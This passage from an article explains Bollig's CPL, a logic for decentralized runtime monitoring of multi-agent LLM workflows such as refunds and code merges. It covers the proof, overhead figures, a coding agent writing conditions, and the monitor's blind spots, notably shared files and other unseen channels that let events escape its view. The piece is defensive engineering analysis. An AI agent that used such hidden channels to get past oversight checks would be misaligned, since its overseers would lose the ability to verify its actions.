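An agent that relied on the latest message it received would change the status back to "matched". With CPL, the payer can instead check the condition `@Checker((status ≠ withdrawn) since (status = matched))`, which is false here because the withdrawal came after the match in the checker's own history.

Ordinary code evaluates the condition and chooses the branch, so the language model behind the payer doesn't have to read or understand any of this. In one of Bollig's tests, the last agent in a chain of four could act on a coin toss recorded by the first, even though the messages themselves contained only a meaningless token.

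### What was proved and measured

Bollig proves that after each event, the value an agent's monitor has computed for a formula is the value the definitions give it. This holds for any number of agents and any order of delivery. Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, has checked the proof. The proof covers the algorithm but not the Python code that implements it.

*Efficient decentralized monitoring of safety in distributed systems* (Sen, Vardhan and colleagues, 2004) introduced the idea of sending such tables with messages. Its logic assumed that every process knew the others' initial values, whereas CPL allows an agent to have no information about another.

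The costs are small for a few agents and grow with the number of agents, conditions and variables:

| Workflow | Agents | Time to process a received message | Extra data per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | 4 | 0.07 ms | 1.2 KB |
| 16 conditions, 4 variables | 2 | 0.15 ms | 1.1 KB |
| 16 conditions, 4 variables | 32 | 0.56 ms | 17.0 KB |
| 128 conditions, 128 variables | 8 | 2.9 ms | 58.0 KB |

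These times, which exclude encoding and sending the data, are negligible compared with a language model's response time. The measurements used artificial events, so they don't show how often the conditions would stop a real mistake.

Bollig also tested whether a coding agent could write the conditions. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, received short descriptions of two tasks and attempted each one three times. The harder task required a condition under which a pass stays valid until a failure cancels it. All three final versions of this condition gave the right answer for all 27 possible histories of three status updates.

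One attempt first put `since` outside the `@` operator, which applied it to the deciding agent's history instead of the tester's. The deciding agent hears from the tester only after all three updates, so if the tests pass and further checking then begins, it sees only "checking" and misses the pass. The coding agent found the mistake with tests it had written itself. Three attempts per task are very few, and neither task required the result to concern the right item (for a shop, the right customer).

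### When permission is withdrawn

For the plain refund rule, checking only visible events is stricter than reading the merged log, but it can be more lenient when a later event takes permission away. In Bollig's main example, one agent tests a software patch and another decides whether to merge it. The tests pass, and the result reaches the merging agent. Another test then fails, but the merging agent decides before that report arrives. The condition for merging holds on the events visible to that agent, so it merges a patch that has already failed a test. Bollig points out that a monitor reading a log ordered by when messages were sent would have blocked the merge.

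The merging agent used all the information it had, and no condition evaluated by that agent alone could have done better. The shop can close the gap for refunds the same way as for Agent-C's outdated order statuses, by putting the check and the payment in a single database transaction.

### Channels the monitor cannot see

The theorem assumes that every message between the agents carries the clock and the table. In Lamport's example of information taking another route, a person makes a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who makes a second request on a different computer. The system may put the second request first, because it has no record of the call. Cheriton and Skeen, in *Understanding the Limitations of Causally and Totally Ordered Communication*, likewise observe that a message system can track only its own messages. MIT CSAIL notes on their argument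 (2013) give a shared database as an example of such a hidden channel.

AI agents often have access to shared files. ZipperGen treats a tool call as a step by one agent and doesn't look inside it, so if the checker writes to a file and the payer reads it, the monitor records two unconnected steps. This can cause errors in both directions:

| What the checker writes in the file | What its messages have said | What the payer's condition does | Error |
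|---|---|---|---|
| u1's identity matches | nothing yet | blocks the refund | false alarm |
| u1's match is withdrawn | u1's identity matches | allows the refund | missed violation |

In the second case, the payer may even have read the withdrawal before it paid.

One of Lamport's remedies is to pass the ordering information along the other route as well. The shop could treat the file as another participant, so that writing to it counts as sending a message and reading it as receiving one. The software that handles the file would store the writer's clock and table with the contents, and the reader's monitor would merge them as usual. This also works for an outside service, such as a ticketing system, if it has a field that can hold the extra data. It doesn't work for routes the shop has overlooked, and there may be many of these if an agent can run arbitrary commands.

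Lamport's other remedy is to synchronise the computers' real clocks. If the clocks never differ by more than the shortest time information takes to get from one agent to another, an event can't get an earlier timestamp than its cause. (Strictly, the difference must be slightly smaller, to allow for clocks that run slow.) With clocks accurate to 5 milliseconds and a file that takes at least 20 milliseconds to write and read, the log will never show the payer acting on a result before the checker produced it. But accurate timestamps don't show whether the payer received the result. The kettle refund would still pass even if all five times in the merged log above were correct.
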